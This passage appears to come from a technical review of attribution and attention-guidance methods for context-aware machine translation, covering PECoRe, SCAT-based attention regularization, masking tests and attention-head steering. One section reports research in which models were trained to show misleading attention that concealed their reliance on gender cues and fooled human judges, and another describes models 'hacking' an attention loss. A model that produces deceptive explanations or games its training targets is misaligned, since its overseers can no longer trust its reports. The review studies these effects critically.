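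No translator would mark "10:00" as a reason for how to write a rugby score, so this attribution would get a poor plausibility score. But it is informative because it is odd. A developer who saw only the translation might suspect a problem with numbers in general, while the attribution suggests that the model tends to repeat formats from earlier sentences. A contrastive test would be unlikely to find this fault, since someone would first have to think of writing examples for it.

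In another passage, a "mob of market women" forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris". French uses the masculine "ils" for a mixed group, and OpusMT Large translates "they" as "ils" without context, but as the feminine "elles" with context. PECoRe traces "elles" to the mob of market women, "foule de femmes du marché" in the French context, so the model seems to have linked "they" to the women instead of to the king and Madam Elizabeth, whom a translator would have marked.

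In both examples, the translation changed when Sarti and colleagues removed the context, which shows that the context caused the error. Only the attribution provides evidence that particular words in the context were responsible. "Madame Elizabeth" is also feminine and might have contributed to "elles". One could test whether "women" and "femmes" were responsible by changing them to "men" and "hommes" and checking whether the model returns to "ils". A similar test for the rugby score would be to write the starting time as "10 am". Sarti and colleagues report no such tests.

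In another of their examples, an error spreads from one sentence to the next. In a passage on reindeer husbandry, mBART-50 first mistranslates "reindeer" as "renards" ("foxes"). Without context, it correctly translates the word as "rennes" in a later sentence, but with context it repeats "renards". PECoRe traces this repetition to the first mistake. Sarti (2026), in *From Insights to Impact*, a summary of a doctoral thesis that includes PECoRe, lists occasional overreliance on the translated context among the weaknesses that the method exposed, along with pronouns linked to the wrong noun.

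Sarti and colleagues also show cases where the context helped. Without it, OpusMT Large expands CEP, the name of an electoral council, as "Conseil Européen" ("European Council"). When given the context, the model produces "Conseil électoral provisoire" ("provisional electoral council"), which PECoRe traces to the same name in the previous sentence. However, all of these examples were selected, and Sarti and colleagues do not report how often PECoRe found a fault in the Wikipedia passages or how often its explanation looked wrong.

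### Later uses

PECoRe is now available as a command, `attribute-context`, in the Python library Inseq, and Sarti and colleagues recommend this version over their original code. It works with both encoder-decoder models and large language models from Hugging Face's Transformers library, as long as the user can run the model and see its internal calculations. According to Inseq's documentation, the command selects context-sensitive words by KL divergence and uses a cut-off of one standard deviation in both steps. By default, the second step explains only the probability of the chosen word. A user who wants to know why the model preferred "elles" to "ils" has to select a contrastive function.

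In *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a small language model answers a question about Hawaii using Wikipedia passages. The command's output indicated that the passages had little influence on the answer itself, which suggested that the model had already learned the answer. When the researchers asked the question again without the passages, the model still answered correctly. This supports the finding, but the check is not fully independent because PECoRe's first step also removes the context.

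Qi and colleagues use the same two steps in MIRAGE, a method that adds citations to answers based on retrieved documents. MIRAGE detects the words of an answer that depend on the documents, traces them to words in those documents and cites the documents that contain them. Qi and colleagues compared the citations with human judgements of whether a document supports an answer, in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. They could use only the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples for which the model reproduced the answer that people had judged. MIRAGE agreed with the judgements 83.4% of the time on average, or 86.7% after they set its cut-off using 142 judged examples. A separate model with 11 billion parameters, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, reached 84.2% when given English translations. But the human judgements show whether a document supports an answer, not whether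 the model used it. In an example from another dataset, an answer about why airlines overbook flights attributed its figures to "Science ABC". MIRAGE cited two documents with that name in their titles because both had made the name more likely to appear in the answer, but only one supported the answer.

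## Training models to attend to the marked words

In the studies described so far, researchers compared attributions with human marks after a model had finished training. Yin and colleagues also used the marks during training, by adding a penalty for attention outside the marked words, a technique known as attention regularization. They then hid those words to see how much the resulting models depended on them. This test is important because a model trained to agree with the marks will probably agree with them more, and that alone doesn't show that its choice of pronoun has changed.

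### The penalty

A translation model normally trains on a loss that falls as the model gives the human translation a higher probability. For SCAT examples, Yin and colleagues add the KL divergence, which they also use to compare attention with the marks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is one head's attention for the pronoun, $q$ divides the weight equally among the marked words, $n$ is the length of the input in tokens, and $\lambda$ is 10. For an input of 100 tokens, the divergence is therefore multiplied by 0.1.

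Attention weights come from raw scores $s_j$ through a softmax, and the gradient of the divergence with respect to each score is simply

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \alpha)}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j - q_j$$

Training moves each score against its gradient. In the ten-word example used earlier for the agreement measures, the marked words 3 and 7 have weights of 0.30 and 0.10 and a target of 0.50 each. Their gradients are −0.20 and −0.40, so their scores rise. Word 5 is unmarked, with a weight of 0.25 and a target of 0, so its gradient is +0.25 and its score falls.

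Yin and colleagues print the penalty with a minus sign, as $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$. Since training minimises the loss, this would reward the model for moving its attention away from the marked words, and the reward would grow without bound as a marked word's weight approached zero. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, because attention in the decoders of their trained models moved towards the marks, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which uses the same KL divergence to train hate speech detectors, writes it as a positive quantity to minimise.

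*Disagreeing Rationales* also gives the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, q)$, which might suit pronouns better. Suppose a translator marked "son" and "rapport" and the head put all its weight on "rapport", which is enough to determine the gender. Yin and colleagues' version would be infinite, while the reverse would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Both versions discourage attention to good cues that translators left unmarked. If the French context also contains "Il est important" and the translator marked only "rapport", the penalty trains the head to ignore "Il".

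### Two models and an unclear description

Yin and colleagues trained two models with the penalty. The "from-scratch" model started from random weights and trained with the penalty from the beginning. The "pretrained" model first learned to translate without the penalty, then continued training with it. During training with the penalty, each batch came from SCAT with probability 0.2.

They tried applying the penalty to the first attention head of different layers. For the model trained from scratch, they settled on three heads at once: one in the self-attention of the top encoder layer, one in the cross-attention of the top decoder layer and one in the self-attention of the bottom decoder layer.

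The paper contradicts itself about which attention was regularized in the pretrained model. It first says that the default version regularizes self-attention in the top decoder layer, but later says that only encoder self-attention was regularized. The first statement is more likely to be right, because the main results match the appendix's scores for decoder self-attention and not those for encoder self-attention. But the main results also match the appendix's scores for all three kinds of attention together. Two separate training runs are unlikely to produce the same figures on all nine measures, so one of these rows may be a copying error.

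The choice matters because the marks are unevenly divided between the languages. Of the 12,616 annotations with five earlier sentences, at most 1,880 (15%) contain any mark in English. Encoder self-attention and cross-attention cover only the English text, so there are few marked examples for training them with a penalty. Yin and colleagues do not explain what target they use when no English word is marked.

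### Effects on translation

Yin and colleagues measure translation quality with BLEU and with COMET, a neural-network score that tends to agree with human judgements better than BLEU does. For the French context, they supplied either a human translation or the model's own earlier output. They also had the models translate 4,015 pronoun examples not used for regularization, and calculated an F-measure for how well the pronouns matched those in the human translation.

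| | Baseline | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, human French context | 33.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 |
| COMET, human French context | 41.7 | 42.3 | 36.9 |
| BLEU, model's own French context | 29.0 | 30.2 | 29.3 |
| COMET, model's own French context | 37.1 | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| F-measure, ambiguous pronouns | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| F-measure, other words | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Contrastive test, 4,015 pronouns | 90.0% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
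| DiscEval-MT, 200 pronouns | 60.0% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| DiscEval-MT, 200 word choices | 55.0% | 56.0% | 52.5% |

The from-scratch model is at least slightly better than the baseline on everything except the F-measure for other words, which doesn't change. The pretrained model has the best pronoun translations but pays for them in general quality, losing 1.2 BLEU points and 4.8 COMET points when it has the human context. (The paper's introduction gives the improvements as 0.54 BLEU and 14.7% in contrastive evaluation. The table gives 0.4 and, for the DiscEval-MT pronouns, 15%.)

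The rise from 60.0% to 69.0% is the most striking result, but it is fragile. It amounts to 18 more correct answers out of 200, and the choice of examples alone could easily move a score on this test by three or four points. The result also depends on which heads Yin and colleagues regularized. When they trained models from scratch with the penalty on only one kind of attention, the scores were 59.5%, 65.0% and 66.0%. The lowest, from regularizing encoder self-attention, is slightly below the baseline.

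The F-measure is better evidence because it comes from a much larger test in which the models produce their own translations. Every regularized version scored between 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.36 for the baseline. However, Yin and colleagues trained each version only once, so their significance tests account for the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs.

Neither model improved significantly on word choice. Yin and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the training marks were for pronouns and the two tasks depend on different cues.

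### Hiding the marked words

Yin and colleagues hid parts of the text to test whether the models relied on them, and repeated the contrastive test on SCAT with all three models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Hidden | Baseline | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| The marked words | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| A random 10% of context words | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
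| The English context | 65.5% | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| The French context | 70.6% | 75.3% | 67.6% |
| All context | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

The pretrained model depends on the marked words far more than the baseline does. Hiding them lowers the baseline's score by 7.4 points, the from-scratch model's by 15.0 and the pretrained model's by 31.7, or 23%, 44% and 86% of their respective advantages over guessing. Hiding random words lowers all three scores by similar amounts, between 6.3 and 7.4 points.

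The random condition is an imperfect control because it probably hides more than twice as many words, and it hides words of every kind, whereas translators mostly marked nouns, pronouns and determiners. Hiding the same number of unmarked nouns would be fairer. But these flaws mainly affect comparisons within one column. Hiding the same marked words reduced the baseline's performance only a quarter as much as it reduced the pretrained model's, so neither the number nor the type of hidden words can explain the difference between the models.

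Text with hidden words is also unlike ordinary training data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) warns that removing words often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences that cause irregular behaviour. Random hiding partly controls for this, and the pretrained model tolerates it well, but it may still be unusually sensitive to a gap in one particular place. An attention head that has learned to find the antecedent may attend to the blank that replaces it, or to another noun of the wrong gender, and the model could then do worse than guessing on some examples. The 55.0% is an average, so it could combine examples where the model guesses with others where the remaining words mislead it. The 31.7-point loss therefore measures the effect of hiding these words in this way, and only part of it may come from the missing information.

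Oddly, the pretrained model does worse without the marked words (55.0%) than without any context (68.7%). Yin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant context can be harmful, which is plausible, but a simpler explanation is possible. About half of the annotations with five earlier sentences have a mark in the current French sentence, a feature of SCAT that Sarti and colleagues criticised. If hiding the marked words covered these marks, while hiding "all context" removed only the earlier sentences, then half of the examples kept a cue in the no-context test that they lost in the marked-words test. It is unclear from the paper which words each test hid.

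The last row is also surprising, because most of the improvement on this test remains when the models can't see the context. The pretrained model beats the baseline by 4.2 points with everything visible and by 3.4 points with all context hidden. For the from-scratch model, the leads are 1.9 and 1.8 points. Seeing the context adds 17.2 points to the baseline's score, 17.3 to the from-scratch model's and 18.0 to the pretrained model's, so the total benefit of context barely changed. The training seems to have made the models depend on different words without making context as a whole much more useful to them, at least on SCAT.

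### Attention and reliance before and after training

A model's attention can agree with the human marks even when the model barely relies on the marked words. In the baseline, one encoder head put 61% of its attention on marked words, yet hiding those words hurt the model hardly more than hiding random ones. In the pretrained model, the best encoder head's share fell to 53%, while the loss from hiding the marked words more than quadrupled. Judging reliance by the best encoder head would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

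The small number of English marks may explain part of this. Most SCAT examples have no marked English word, so unless the 1,000 test examples are very unlike the rest, an average over all of them could not reach 61% in the English text. The figure probably covers only the minority of examples with a marked English word, whereas the hiding test also covers the French marks.

Decoder attention fits the hiding test better. In cross-attention, the best head's share of attention on marked words rises from 13% in the baseline to 28% in the from-scratch model and 63% in the pretrained model. In decoder self-attention, the best head's share rises from 10% to 20% to 31%. Reliance increases in the same order. This doesn't establish that decoder attention is a good guide to reliance in general, because there are only three models and training could have raised both attention and reliance.

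In the hiding test, the baseline and the from-scratch model lose more without the English context, but the pretrained model loses more without the French (19.1 points against 13.7). We would expect this if the penalty had trained a decoder head to attend to the marked French words, so the result supports the passage that says Yin and colleagues regularized decoder self-attention.

Even after training, the models' attention differed greatly from the marks. Training used KL divergence to measure this difference, and the lowest value in either regularized model was 3.2, compared with 3.6 for uniform attention and 0 for perfect agreement. The pretrained model nevertheless came to rely heavily on the marked words.

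### The penalty or the extra practice

The two regularized models differ from the baseline in their mix of training data as well as in the penalty. A fifth of their batches came from 11,471 SCAT examples and the rest from about 16 million subtitle examples. If batches were of equal size, each SCAT example appeared roughly 350 times as often as an ordinary one. The models were also trained to translate the SCAT examples, whose source has equal numbers of "il", "elle", "ils" and "elles". Training on a balanced set of hard pronouns could by itself teach a model to look for the antecedent instead of defaulting to the masculine.

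Yin and colleagues describe no model trained on the same batches without the penalty, so their results can't separate the two effects. The models that Sarti and colleagues used for PECoRe had further training on SCAT without an attention penalty, and they got more than half of the SCAT+ pronouns right with the context but wrong without it. This suggests that practice alone can help a lot, though the models and tests differ too much from those of Yin and colleagues for a direct comparison.

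So the hiding test shows that the whole training procedure increased reliance on the marked words, but how much of the increase came from guiding attention is unknown. A second useful control would apply the penalty with randomly chosen words as the target. If reliance on the true cues rose just as much, the human marks would not be the reason.

### Attention that only looks right

Training attention to match human marks may not make the model use the marked words when it translates. The penalty constrains a few of the model's 144 heads, and the easiest way to reduce it may be for those heads to attend to "rapport" while the rest of the network chooses the pronoun as before.

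Experiments outside context-aware translation show that training can change a model's attention without changing which words it uses. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) did the opposite of training models to attend to marked words, penalising them for attending to words they needed. In one task, models classified Wikipedia biographies as male or female, with labels based only on the pronouns. A version of the language model BERT classified 72.8% correctly without the pronouns and 100% with them. After training with the penalty, every attention head gave the pronouns less than 0.001% of its attention, yet accuracy was 99.9%, so the model was still using them.

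The same trick worked on a small English–German translation model that used a recurrent network instead of a transformer. Attention to the source words corresponding to each output word fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, close to the 5.9% that uniform attention would give. BLEU fell only from 24.4 to 23.7, whereas a model forced to attend uniformly scored 18.5.

Pruthi and colleagues found some of the ways models get around the penalty. In a recurrent classifier, information about the pronouns had already spread to neighbouring positions, so cutting off all attention to the pronouns after training left accuracy above 99%. In a simpler model that could not spread information between positions, the pronouns' vectors grew longer, which compensated for their tiny weights. Three graduate students who saw one model's original attention thought gender had influenced 66% of its predictions. When they saw the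 manipulated attention, they thought gender had influenced none of the predictions, although that model also relied on gender.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* tests the objection more directly, by training attention towards human marks and checking whether the attributions from other methods change too. Its models classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives agreement with the marks as the area under the ROC curve, in percent, where a random ranking would score 50.

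| Attribution method | No guidance | Guided top-layer attention | Guided attention across all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention combined across layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Guiding the top layer brought that layer's attention much closer to the human markings but left most of the other attributions almost unchanged. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* calls this "hacking" the loss, because the model can still use unmarked words in lower layers, where the penalty doesn't apply. Guiding attention across all layers changed every attribution, but only when the researchers required the penalty to be very low. Accuracy then fell, with the F1 score on film reviews from another site dropping from 91.2 to 89.2.

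The pretrained translation model doesn't fit the sceptic's description. If only its attention had changed, and not its decisions, hiding the marked words should have lowered its performance about as much as the baseline's. Yin and colleagues' evidence is more direct than the film-review study's, because they changed the input and watched the output, while the film-review study infers reliance from other attributions. In both studies, though, the models that clearly came to rely more on the marked words also became worse at their main task, while lighter guidance did no harm.

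Differences between the tasks may explain why guidance changed reliance more easily in translation. In the film-review dataset, people marked 46% of the words, according to Kamp and colleagues. Many different words can reveal whether a reviewer liked a film, so a model can do well without any particular one. A French pronoun often depends on only one or two words, so the translation loss and the attention penalty both train the model to use them. This is a guess, but one could check it by measuring how often SCAT's unmarked words are enough to determine the gender.

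### Plausibility is easy to train

Training a model to agree with human marks takes little effort. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a single attention head of BERT to match the words that annotators had marked in English social media posts. F1 on the marked words rose from 0.122 to 0.648, while F1 on the classification task rose only from 0.671 to 0.683. They tried this with each of the 12 heads in the layer, and all worked about equally well. If any head can learn to match the marks, the match probably reveals little about how that head contributed to the classification.

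Eilertsen and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as more faithful, but their evidence is mixed. When they removed the words that the trained head highlighted, the model's confidence fell by 0.417. The drop with ordinary BERT attention in an earlier study was 0.447, so the highlighted words mattered no more than before. The supervised model did better on the reverse test, in which it saw only the highlighted words. In Portuguese, where it agreed with the annotators better than most alternatives, removing its highlighted words lowered confidence by 0.454. Standard attribution methods applied to other models, including one of the same type without attention supervision, mostly found words whose removal lowered confidence by more than 0.8.

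Other researchers have reported similar gains in plausibility. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges preferred explanations from attention trained on human marks. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that supervision can make attention more plausible without reducing accuracy, and treats faithfulness as a separate question. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) also uses this kind of supervision, applying a KL penalty to the final layer of a model that retrieves evidence for language models. The film-review classifiers learned to satisfy a similar single-layer target with little change elsewhere.

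Supervision can also make attention more faithful. *CAMAL* (2026) trains image models to attend to regions outlined in advance, then removes pixels in order of attention and records how fast the model's confidence falls. Attention from *CAMAL* did better on this test than attention from an earlier supervision method or an unsupervised model. *CAMAL* also notes that recent research on attention supervision has not included such tests, so Yin and colleagues' hiding test was a check that much later work left out.

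The benefits of human marks for accuracy are unpredictable. Kamp and colleagues regularized the attention of four small language models on 14 classification tasks and saw an average improvement in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. The largest gain they highlight was 14%, for BERT on recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics. They also cite an experiment that used eye-tracking data to guide models in linking pronouns to antecedents and mostly found no improvement. That result is discouraging for the suggestion that eye-tracking could replace translators' marks.

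### Other ways to direct attention in translation

Tang and Hardmeier (2024) changed the model's design in *Mention Attention for Pronoun Translation* because of the low agreement in Yin and colleagues' decoders. They added an attention block to the decoder that attends only to nouns, pronouns, names, numbers and symbols in the English sentence. The method needs no human marks because software labels these words during training and the model learns to predict the labels itself.

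On English–German news, the accuracy of translated pronouns rose from 60.1 to 61.2, and from 50.4 to 52.2 for the ambiguous "it" and "they". On the contrastive test by Müller and colleagues, accuracy stayed at 48.7%, but it fell from 76.2% to 74.3% when the antecedent was in the same sentence as the pronoun. The model's input included no earlier sentences, so most of the antecedents were missing. The model was also trained further from the finished baseline, and the extra training could account for gains this small.

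In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) trained selected attention heads to attend to antecedents and raised pronoun accuracy by up to five points. No one appears to have repeated the SCAT training on a large language model, or to have combined it with a test that swaps the antecedent for a noun of the other gender. Such a test would avoid the blanks that make the 55.0% figure hard to interpret.

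## Changing attention heads to see whether they matter

Training with SCAT marks changed many parts of Yin and colleagues' models at once. Mąka and colleagues ran a more direct experiment on several trained translation models. They changed what one attention head attends to, repeated the contrastive test, and did this for every head in turn. They also recorded how much each head normally attends to the antecedent, to check whether the heads that attend to it are the ones that matter.

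### Setting a head's attention by hand

Mąka and colleagues choose a weight $C$ for the antecedent, usually 0.01 or 0.99, and change only the antecedent's raw score, the number that goes into the softmax, to produce it. If the antecedent has $n$ tokens, each gets the score

$$\tilde{H} = \log\left(\frac{C}{n\,(1-C)}\,R\right), \qquad R = \sum_{k\ \text{not in antecedent}} e^{H_k}$$

where $H_k$ is the original raw score of word $k$. The formula follows from requiring the antecedent's share of the softmax, $n e^{\tilde{H}} / (n e^{\tilde{H}} + R)$, to equal $C$.

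Suppose that a head reads the French context "On dispose de son rapport" when the model is about to choose the pronoun:

| | On | dispose | de | son | rapport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{H}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Original weight | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Weight with $C$ = 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.990 |
| Weight with $C$ = 0.01 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.619 | 0.010 |

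Here $R$ is 8. For $C$ = 0.99, the raw score of "rapport" rises from 0.69 to ln(99 × 8) = 6.67, and for $C$ = 0.01 it falls to ln(8 / 99) = −2.52. The weights of the other words keep their proportions, so "son" always has five times the weight of "On".

The example also shows a weakness of the method. Taking attention away from "rapport" gives more of it to "son", which is also masculine, so the model may still choose "il". Accuracy can therefore stay the same even though the head was supplying the gender. Setting the attention on "rapport" to 0.99 instead removes nearly all attention from the other words, including "son". Mąka and colleagues ignore any loss of accuracy at 0.99 because it may come from words that the head no longer attends to.

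They tested OPUS-MT, a small English–German model with the standard 144 heads, and NLLB-200, a multilingual model with 576 heads in the version they used. They fine-tuned both on TED talks with one previous sentence of context in each language, and made another version of OPUS-MT with three previous sentences. For comparison, they kept versions without context and tested them only on examples where the antecedent was in the same sentence as the pronoun.

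The experiments used Müller and colleagues' German test and the French test from which SCAT was drawn. Both use automatic labels for the antecedent, so the experiments don't cover the other words that translators mark.

### Heads that attend and heads that matter

Mąka and colleagues examined attention from the English pronoun to the English antecedent, and from the translated pronoun to the English pronoun, the English antecedent and the translated antecedent. Most heads paid little attention to any of these words. The researchers sorted the heads into six groups:

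| Attends to the word? | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.99 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No change | No change | Irrelevant to the pronoun |
| Yes | Falls | Rises | Useful, and could be more so |
| Yes | Falls | No change | Already as useful as it can be |
| Yes | No change | Rises | Attends too weakly in some examples, while other heads help in the rest |
| Yes | No change | No change | Important for some other task |
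| No | No change | Rises | Could help, but the model doesn't use it this way |

In the German model, one head in the top decoder layer mattered far more than any other. Setting its attention to the German antecedent to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and setting it to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5. The version with one sentence of context normally gets 78.4% of the pronouns right, and guessing would get 33%, so the drop removed more than a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing.

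Other heads had similar attention patterns but much less influence. Six cross-attention heads clearly linked the German pronoun to the English "it", but only two of them affected accuracy. In NLLB-200, one encoder head attended to the English antecedent during translation into German, but changing that head made no difference. By contrast, a head in the second encoder layer of OPUS-MT did not normally attend to the antecedent, but forcing it to do so raised accuracy by up to 2 points.

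Picking the head that agrees best with human marks could therefore select one that has no effect on the pronoun.

Mąka and colleagues also checked whether each model was right more often when a given head attended more to the relevant word. For the influential decoder head, the correlation between attention and a correct answer was above 0.3, the highest in the German model. But some heads with low correlations had large effects when changed, so they could not have been identified from correlations alone.

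The largest effects in both models came from decoder self-attention. In Yin and colleagues' baseline, the best agreement with human marks was in the encoder, and decoder self-attention barely matched them. The two results come from different models and target words, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that the part of a model that best matches human marks is also the most influential. Mąka and colleagues also gave the decoder an advantage in their tests by supplying a human translation of the context instead of the model's own.

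It is also unclear what information the influential head uses. At each step, the decoder takes one word as input and predicts the next. Its input is "son" when it predicts "rapport", and "rapport" becomes the input only at the following step. The head attends to the step at which the model predicted the antecedent, when the input was the word before it. In German that word is often an article, such as "die" in "die Fledermaus", and articles also show gender. The head could be using the article, the noun the model was about to predict, or both. In Mohammed and Niculae's German experiment, replacing the antecedent did not reduce their encoder-decoder model's accuracy, so the article is a serious possibility.

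### German, French and pairs of heads

NLLB-200 translates into both German and French, so Mąka and colleagues could compare the same heads in each language. With one sentence of context, its accuracy was 78.0% in German and 91.9% in French. Changing the heads generally had smaller effects in French, perhaps because there was less room for improvement.

Several encoder heads attended to the English antecedent when the model translated into French, and one did when it translated into German, but none of them affected accuracy. One decoder head attended to the translated antecedent in both languages. In German, it correlated with correct answers more strongly than any other head, and reducing its attention lowered accuracy. In French, changing its attention had no effect. A head can therefore attend to the same thing in two languages but affect accuracy in only one. Eight other heads behaved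 similarly in both languages.

The researchers also forced pairs of promising heads to attend at 0.99 at the same time. If one head alone gains 3 points and another gains 2, an overlap of 20% means the pair gains 4 points instead of 5. The overlap was below 30% for every pair, so these heads mostly help in different ways or on different examples.

Few heads would give one word 99% of their attention, so a gain at 0.99 shows what the model can do in an unusual state. But Mąka and colleagues also tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the German models, and accuracy mostly moved in one direction as the weight increased, so the effects were not confined to the extremes.

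### Making the change permanent

Forcing a head to attend to the antecedent requires someone to label the antecedent first, which is impractical for new text. Mąka and colleagues therefore trained individual heads to attend to it on their own. They adjusted only the parameters that produce the chosen head's raw scores, until these scores resembled the ones that $C$ = 0.99 would give. They trained on 8,347 pronouns from TED talks, using antecedents that a program had found. The table gives the results for the influential decoder head.

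| German model | Unchanged | Attention forced to 0.99 | Head tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 81.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| One sentence of context | 78.4% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Three sentences of context | 79.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% |

The study's reported gain of up to 5 points comes from the model without context, on examples where the antecedent is in the same sentence. In the context-aware models, the best gains were 3.7 and 3.0 points. With three sentences of context, tuning gained less than half as much as forcing. This may be because only about a fifth of the training examples had an antecedent two or more sentences back. Another possible reason is that the vectors reaching the head don't contain enough information for it to find a distant antecedent.

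The gains are smaller than some that Yin and colleagues achieved by training with human marks, but their cause is much clearer. Head tuning has no translation loss, so the gains can't come from extra training in translating difficult pronouns, which may have helped Yin and colleagues' models. The tuning trains only where one head should attend, and the model translates pronouns in subtitles better even though the training text came from talks. BLEU on TED talks changed by no more than 0.15 points.

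The researchers chose the heads and measured the gains on the same German test. This should exaggerate the gains, but only slightly with up to 12,000 examples. The test is also contrastive, so the gains may not carry over to translations the model generates.

### Shortlisting heads in language models

Testing every head in a large language model takes a lot of computing time. In 2026, the same team (Maka and colleagues) considered ten links between words in EuroLLM 9B, which has 1,344 heads. Testing every combination of head and link would take 13,440 runs of the German pronoun test, or 5,824 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

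They used gradients to find the combinations worth testing. The loss for each example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; P(\text{best wrong word}) - P(\text{correct word})\big)$$

which is zero whenever the model prefers the correct word. They calculated how the loss would change if a given attention weight rose slightly, then averaged over the examples. If the model gives "er" a probability of 0.5 and the correct "sie" 0.3, the loss is 0.2. A head ranks highly if a little more attention to "Fledermaus" would reduce that loss.

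The averaging matters because the gradient for a single example could change sign as the attention increased, whereas the average changed steadily for the three heads that Maka and colleagues examined closely. They then set the attention to 0.99 for the top 3% of combinations and ran the contrastive test on those alone. This took 175 hours for EuroLLM 9B and reduced computation by more than 96% across the study.

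To check the shortlist, they ran full tests on three smaller models. Average precision, the measure used earlier to compare rankings with human marks, was between 0.45 and 0.68 for finding combinations that clearly improved accuracy. When they used only the correct word's probability, ignoring the wrong words, it was below 0.04 in five of the six tests. As with PECoRe's contrastive methods, it was more useful to ask why the model preferred one word over another.

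Maka and colleagues tested 50 combinations of a model, a target language and one of four phenomena, which they describe as 50 phenomena. The four phenomena are gendered pronouns, formality, omitted verbs and nouns whose form depends on their grammatical role, and the target languages are German, French, Polish and Russian. The results for formality and noun forms were not statistically significant. The data for these two have no labelled cues, so the researchers could test only attention to the word being translated.

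### Average attention and accuracy

Maka and colleagues conclude that the average attention a head gives to a word does not necessarily relate to the model's performance. As part of their evidence, they compare two ways to predict how much accuracy rises when a head's attention is set to 0.99. The table gives the correlations for combinations that improved accuracy.

| Model and test | Average attention | Gradient score |
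|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, omitted verbs in German | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The contrast is large, but it doesn't show that heads with high attention are unimportant. A head that already gives the antecedent 90% of its attention has almost no room to give it more, so raising that to 99% should change little, however much the model depends on the head. The correlations with average attention are low partly because the experiment tests which heads would help if they attended more. The gradient score also predicts much less well when the comparison includes combinations that lowered accuracy, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.42.

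Lowering a head's existing attention is a better test of whether the model needs that head. Maka and colleagues did this with two heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, trying attention values from 0.01 to 0.99. One links the translated pronoun to the English pronoun, and the other links a repeated verb to its cue in the translated context. Accuracy didn't fall significantly in any target language, even with almost all of that attention removed. The researchers suggest that other heads with the same function make up for the loss.

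This is good evidence that high attention can have little effect, though it comes from only two heads. The first attends to the word being translated, not the antecedent. To count, a change in accuracy also had to exceed the model's 99% confidence interval, which is about 0.8 points either way for German pronouns. Every run used the same examples, so comparing the answers directly could have detected smaller losses, such as the slight one for the first head in German.

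Comparisons across languages support this. For pronouns in EuroLLM 1.7B, the heads that attended most to the relevant words were largely the same in all four target languages, but the heads that improved accuracy most when forced to attend to those words overlapped much less.

A side experiment shows that an influential head doesn't necessarily help the model copy the word it attends to. Given "Then Tom and Anna went to the house. Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". In sentences like this, forcing one head to attend to the repeated name (here, "Tom") increased EuroLLM 1.7B's preference for the correct name by more than 57%. The head may help rule out the wrong name, but someone who saw only its attention might think it supported "Tom".

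Maka and colleagues also found heads that improved accuracy on several phenomena when they attended to different words. They then tuned two heads and three combinations of head and word that linked the German pronoun to its antecedent. This raised EuroLLM 1.7B's pronoun accuracy, initially 83.1%, by 2.0 to 2.7 points. Tuning another head to attend to the English pronoun raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, although forcing it to do so had raised accuracy by 3.6 points. BLEU fell by up to 0.5 points, while COMET hardly changed.

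### Switching off several heads together

If heads can compensate for one another, changing them one at a time will underestimate their importance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that other components can preserve an effect after researchers switch heads off. Replacing the heads' output with output from contrasting inputs may still change the result, so the paper uses both tests.

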